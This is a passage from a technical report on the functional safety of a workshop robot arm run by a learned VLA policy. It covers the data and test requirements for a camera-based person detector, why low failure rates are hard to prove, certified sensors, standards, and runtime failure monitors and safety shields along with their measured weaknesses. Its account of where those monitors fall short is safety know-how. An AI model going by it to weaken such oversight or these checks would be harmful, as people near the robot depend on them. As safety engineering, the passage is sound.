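The first two terms are the speeds of the person and the arm, *t*₁ is the detection time, *t*₂ is the stopping time and *e* is the measurement error. For a moving hand, the company uses 2.0 m/s, the limit that Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues set in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. With an arm speed of 0.5 m/s, 0.15 seconds for detection, 0.2 seconds for stopping and an error of 5 cm, *d* is 0.925 m. The company rounds this up to 1 m from any part of the arm.

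### Data requirements for detecting a person

Kurzidem and colleagues built a similar detector for a fixed robot arm, using three ceiling cameras. The detector performed poorly on people who were partly hidden, in unusual postures or wearing unexpected clothing. The first three rows of the tray company's ODD cover those conditions.

| Parameter | Levels |
|---|---|
| Visible part of the person | Whole body, upper body, arm, hand only |
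| Posture | Standing, walking, bending, crouching, lying |
| Clothing | Ordinary, high-visibility, long sleeves with gloves, full protective suit |
| Lighting (lux) | The same five levels as for the policy |
| Speed of nearest body part (m/s) | 0–0.5, 0.5–1, 1–1.5, 1.5–2 |
| Direction of approach | Front, side, through the rack |

Operating with a dirty lens is outside the operational design domain (ODD). Software can detect the dirt by checking whether a printed marker is still sharp in the image, and stop the robot if it isn't.

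Labellers outline every visible body part and record whether the nearest one is within 1 m of the robot arm. They take the distance from a separate depth sensor and count readings up to 1.05 m as within 1 m to allow for the sensor's error. Clothing counts as part of a person only when someone is wearing it. Volunteers shouldn't wear reflective tracking markers, because the detector could learn to find the markers instead of the people.

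The data quality requirements are shorter than the policy's:

- PD-1, origin. Each recording shall identify its site, camera, date and participant, with the participant's consent. Pass: every record is complete.
- PD-2, accuracy. Labels shall match what happened. Pass: a second team finds no more than three errors in 300 randomly chosen approaches.
- PD-3, completeness. The data shall combine the conditions. Pass: every possible pair of levels appears in at least 30 approaches by at least ten people.
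- PD-4, representativeness. The data shall reflect ordinary work. Pass: the company weights its results by a month of camera logs, and the test data includes 100 hours with nobody near the arm.
- PD-5, independence. Pass: no person, garment or site appears in both the training and test data.

For the test, 100 new participants each make 30 approaches, spread over 20 new sites. The arm stays switched off while anyone is within reach, and jointed dummies replace people when it moves. An approach counts as a miss unless the detector responds within 0.15 seconds of any body part crossing the 1 m line. The company also counts false stops during the 100 hours with no one present. At 20 frames a second, even one false detection per thousand frames could stop the arm 72 times an hour.

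| Requirement | Whole policy | Person detector | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Ten parameters, 9,765,625 combinations | Six parameters, 4,800 combinations | Detector much easier |
| Pairs to cover | 1,125 | 259 | Detector easier |
| Correct answer | Any acceptable movement, with no complete description | Whether a person is within 1 m, which a sensor can measure | Detector much easier |
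| Origin | Company demonstrations, pooled recordings and web data | Company recordings, plus any pretraining data | Detector easier if trained from scratch |
| Representativeness | Depends partly on the policy's own movements | Depends mainly on people and workplaces | Detector easier |
| Independence | New rooms, with unknown overlap in the web data | New people, clothing and sites | Detector easier, but needs many participants |
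| Testing a new version | New physical trials | Replay of sealed recordings, then a smaller physical check | Detector much easier |
| Required reliability | Set by the harm from a task failure | Set by the performance level | Detector harder |

Replaying recorded images works as a test of the detector because its output doesn't affect the images until the arm starts to stop. Once developers use the test results to change the detector, the recordings need replacing.

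### The problem of very low failure rates

Kurzidem and colleagues aimed for PL b, which they interpreted as fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. On a deliberately difficult test set, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%. They calculated that combining nine consecutive frames would meet the target, because 0.2518⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. They noted that this requires the frames to be statistically independent.

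Consecutive frames are far from independent. If the detector misses someone bending to tie a shoe, it will probably miss them in the next eight frames too. The calculation also compares a probability per nine frames with a limit per hour. At ten frames a second, an hour contains 4,000 separate groups of nine. Even if all the frames were independent, the detector would miss a person who stayed near the arm for a whole group of frames about 0.016 times per hour, roughly 1,600 times the limit.

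The tray company's test has a similar limitation. If the detector misses nobody in 3,000 independent approaches, the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. If approaches by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 approaches provide only as much evidence as about 770 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 0.4%. If only this detector could catch two of the approaches each hour, that bound allows up to 0.008 misses an hour. Demonstrating fewer than 10⁻⁵ misses an hour would take about 600,000 independent approaches without a miss, and demonstrating the PL d limit would take six million.

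Narrowing the function makes the data work feasible, but very high reliability is still hard to prove. The company should use the learned detector only to add stops, never to cancel one the scanner triggers. The formal safety claim would rest on the certified scanner, speed limits and force limits. If those can't keep the risk acceptable when the detector misses a reach, the company needs a physical barrier or a certified sensor that covers the far side of the rack.

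### Certified devices and learned cameras

Conventional 3D sensors already have useful safety ratings. All About Industries' *Sonair unveils world's first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for robots* describes a sensor rated PL d, with fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour and a type-examination certificate from the testing body exida. SICK (2022) introduced safeVisionary2, a camera rated PL c that measures distance by timing reflected light. Cutting Tool Engineering's *SafeVisionary2* (2023) gives its safety range as 2 m, which is enough for a 1 m stop if the camera can be mounted with a clear view.

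These ratings don't transfer to learned recognition, because the hourly failure rates mainly cover equipment faults. A learned detector can miss a crouching person even when all its equipment is working.

Suppliers also sell learned person detectors, often as aids for drivers of mobile machines. SICK's *VISIONARY A-ASSIST* offers one for selective warnings, and IEN Europe's *AI Camera for Collision Warning in Industrial Environments* describes another. LUIS reports that its learned camera is certified to GS-Bau-70, a German testing specification, but this certification is not a performance level. Someone must still act on a warning, so a supplier that offers one claims less than a supplier that offers an automatic stop.

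Agility is using NVIDIA's safety platform in the human-detection system for its humanoid Digit, according to NVIDIA. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reports that TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting parts of that platform for certification readiness in June. Certifying the computer and its operating system would help, but the detector running on them would still need its own evidence. RPTU's *AI safe human robot* describes a research project that combines VLA models, human detection and a safety computer intended to be certifiable to PL e.

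### What the standards work covers

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes using AI inside a safety function from using a conventional safety function to guard AI-controlled equipment. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the report's successor, TS 22440, keeps this distinction in its scope. The TS 22440 volume of worked examples was a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments on 11 April 2026.

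For machinery, Kurzidem and colleagues found that existing standards set the same requirements for AI as for conventional software but offer little guidance on suitable models, metrics or ways to reduce errors. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, also found no universal standard that explicitly governs learned safety functions. Their prototype, which controls who may enter a hazardous area, reached 97% accuracy with a small group of people in a controlled setting. Their work shows that a team can document such a system along the lines of the standards, but not that the system is reliable enough to protect people.

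The conventional route is clearer for now, and an ordinary scanner also avoids the data requirements that EU law can impose on a learned safety function.

### Monitors and filters for VLA policies

A monitor can detect signs that the policy is failing instead of detecting people. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on a VLA policy's internal activity during successful and failed runs. The network outputs a failure score at each moment, and the robot can stop or ask for help when the score crosses a threshold.

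On new tasks in simulation, its average ROC-AUC was 78%, meaning that a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. On a real robot, no tested method exceeded 64% on new tasks. The threshold was supposed to keep the false-alarm rate within a chosen limit, but the rate exceeded that limit on three of five benchmarks. In one real example, the alarm came after the object had slipped from the gripper, which would be too late to keep a tray from falling.

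The action checker from Sun and colleagues did better on its own test set, where it accepted 2% of invalid action chunks and rejected 4.9% of valid ones. But the labels came from a learned estimate of future success, so "invalid" didn't always mean dangerous. The checker also skips the first 20 steps of each run, and if five candidate actions all fail, the robot executes the one with the best score. A safety function would have to stop the robot instead. Both tools could reduce task failures, but neither is reliable enough to justify safety credit.

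In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) let a network small enough to analyse mathematically choose the final action. The network has two layers of 32 units. It takes in safety readings, such as distances to obstacles, and a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 from the foundation model. A verification program looks for regions of safety readings where the small network acts safely whatever the foundation model's numbers are, so the result doesn't depend on understanding the foundation model. The program certified 77% to 99% of the input range, depending on the robot and task. In the rest of the range, a conventional shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

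The certificate is statistical, because the method allows a small part of the certified region to be unsafe. A wheeled robot had no collisions in 18 real runs with the shield active, and collided in 27.8% of runs without it. Eighteen runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 15%. In simulation, the shield lowered one VLA policy's success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. The robots chose among only a few driving actions, so verifying an arm's continuous movements could be much harder.

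### Interventions that cause new failures

A filter that changes movements can push a policy into situations its demonstrations didn't cover. If *h* is the clearance between the arm and an obstacle, one common filter requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*.

With *k* = 1 per second, an arm 20 cm from the obstacle may approach it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the policy's own, and this substitute may send the arm around the obstacle.

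*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) tested such a filter with two VLA policies on two real tasks, placing an obstacle in the arm's usual path. Ordinary policies collided in every run without the filter and in none with it, but with the filter one succeeded in only 5% of runs on each task and the other in 40%. Training on varied paths around the workspace raised success with the filter to between 65% and 90%. Removing the filter from one of these retrained policies brought the collisions back, so the varied demonstrations did not make the filter unnecessary.

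Each result comes from only 20 runs, and 20 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 14%. The filter also used a learned vision model to find the obstacle. The filter can't protect against an obstacle that the model misses, so the model would need its own data requirements.

A simpler choice for the tray company is to slow or stop the arm along its intended path. Huang and colleagues explain that this keeps the policy close to familiar situations but can't take the arm around an obstacle. Waiting is acceptable in a workshop if people soon move away. The company should still include pauses and restarts in its demonstrations and trials, and reduce needless stops so that nobody is tempted to disable the detector.

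### Harm from the task itself

A proximity function can work perfectly while the robot drops a load, spills hot liquid or hands someone the wrong object. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their distance readings can't express the danger of putting a glass cup near a table edge. The problem is more basic for humanoids because, as eWeek's *Nvidia's New 'Halos' System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* points out, they have to touch objects, lift heavy materials and hand things to people.

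The company can reduce some of these harms without trusting the policy. A barcode reader can check the tray before the arm lifts it, and a lid can keep parts inside. Standard safety toecaps withstand 200 joules, well above the roughly 69 joules of a 5 kg tray falling from 1.4 m, but they protect only the toes. If the remaining harm is serious, the company has to rely on its trial evidence about drops or add a mechanical restraint for the tray.

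Stopping can also be dangerous. An arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a shelf keeps the hand trapped, so it may have to back away. Braking from 0.5 m/s in 0.2 seconds can make loose parts slide if their coefficient of friction is below about 0.25, which could unbalance the tray. A walking robot may fall if it loses power. The company has to define and test a safe response for each stage of the task, including what happens to the load.

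A separate safety function is sufficient when people can stay out of reach, the robot can stop without losing its load, and a failed task damages only goods. Sorting light parts in a guarded cell fits that description and needs no learned person detector. Moving covered trays in a shared workshop can also fit if certified equipment limits contact and the company controls the risk from drops. Serving hot drinks beside customers, handing over medicines or lifting a patient does not fit, because the action the policy is meant to perform can itself hurt a person.
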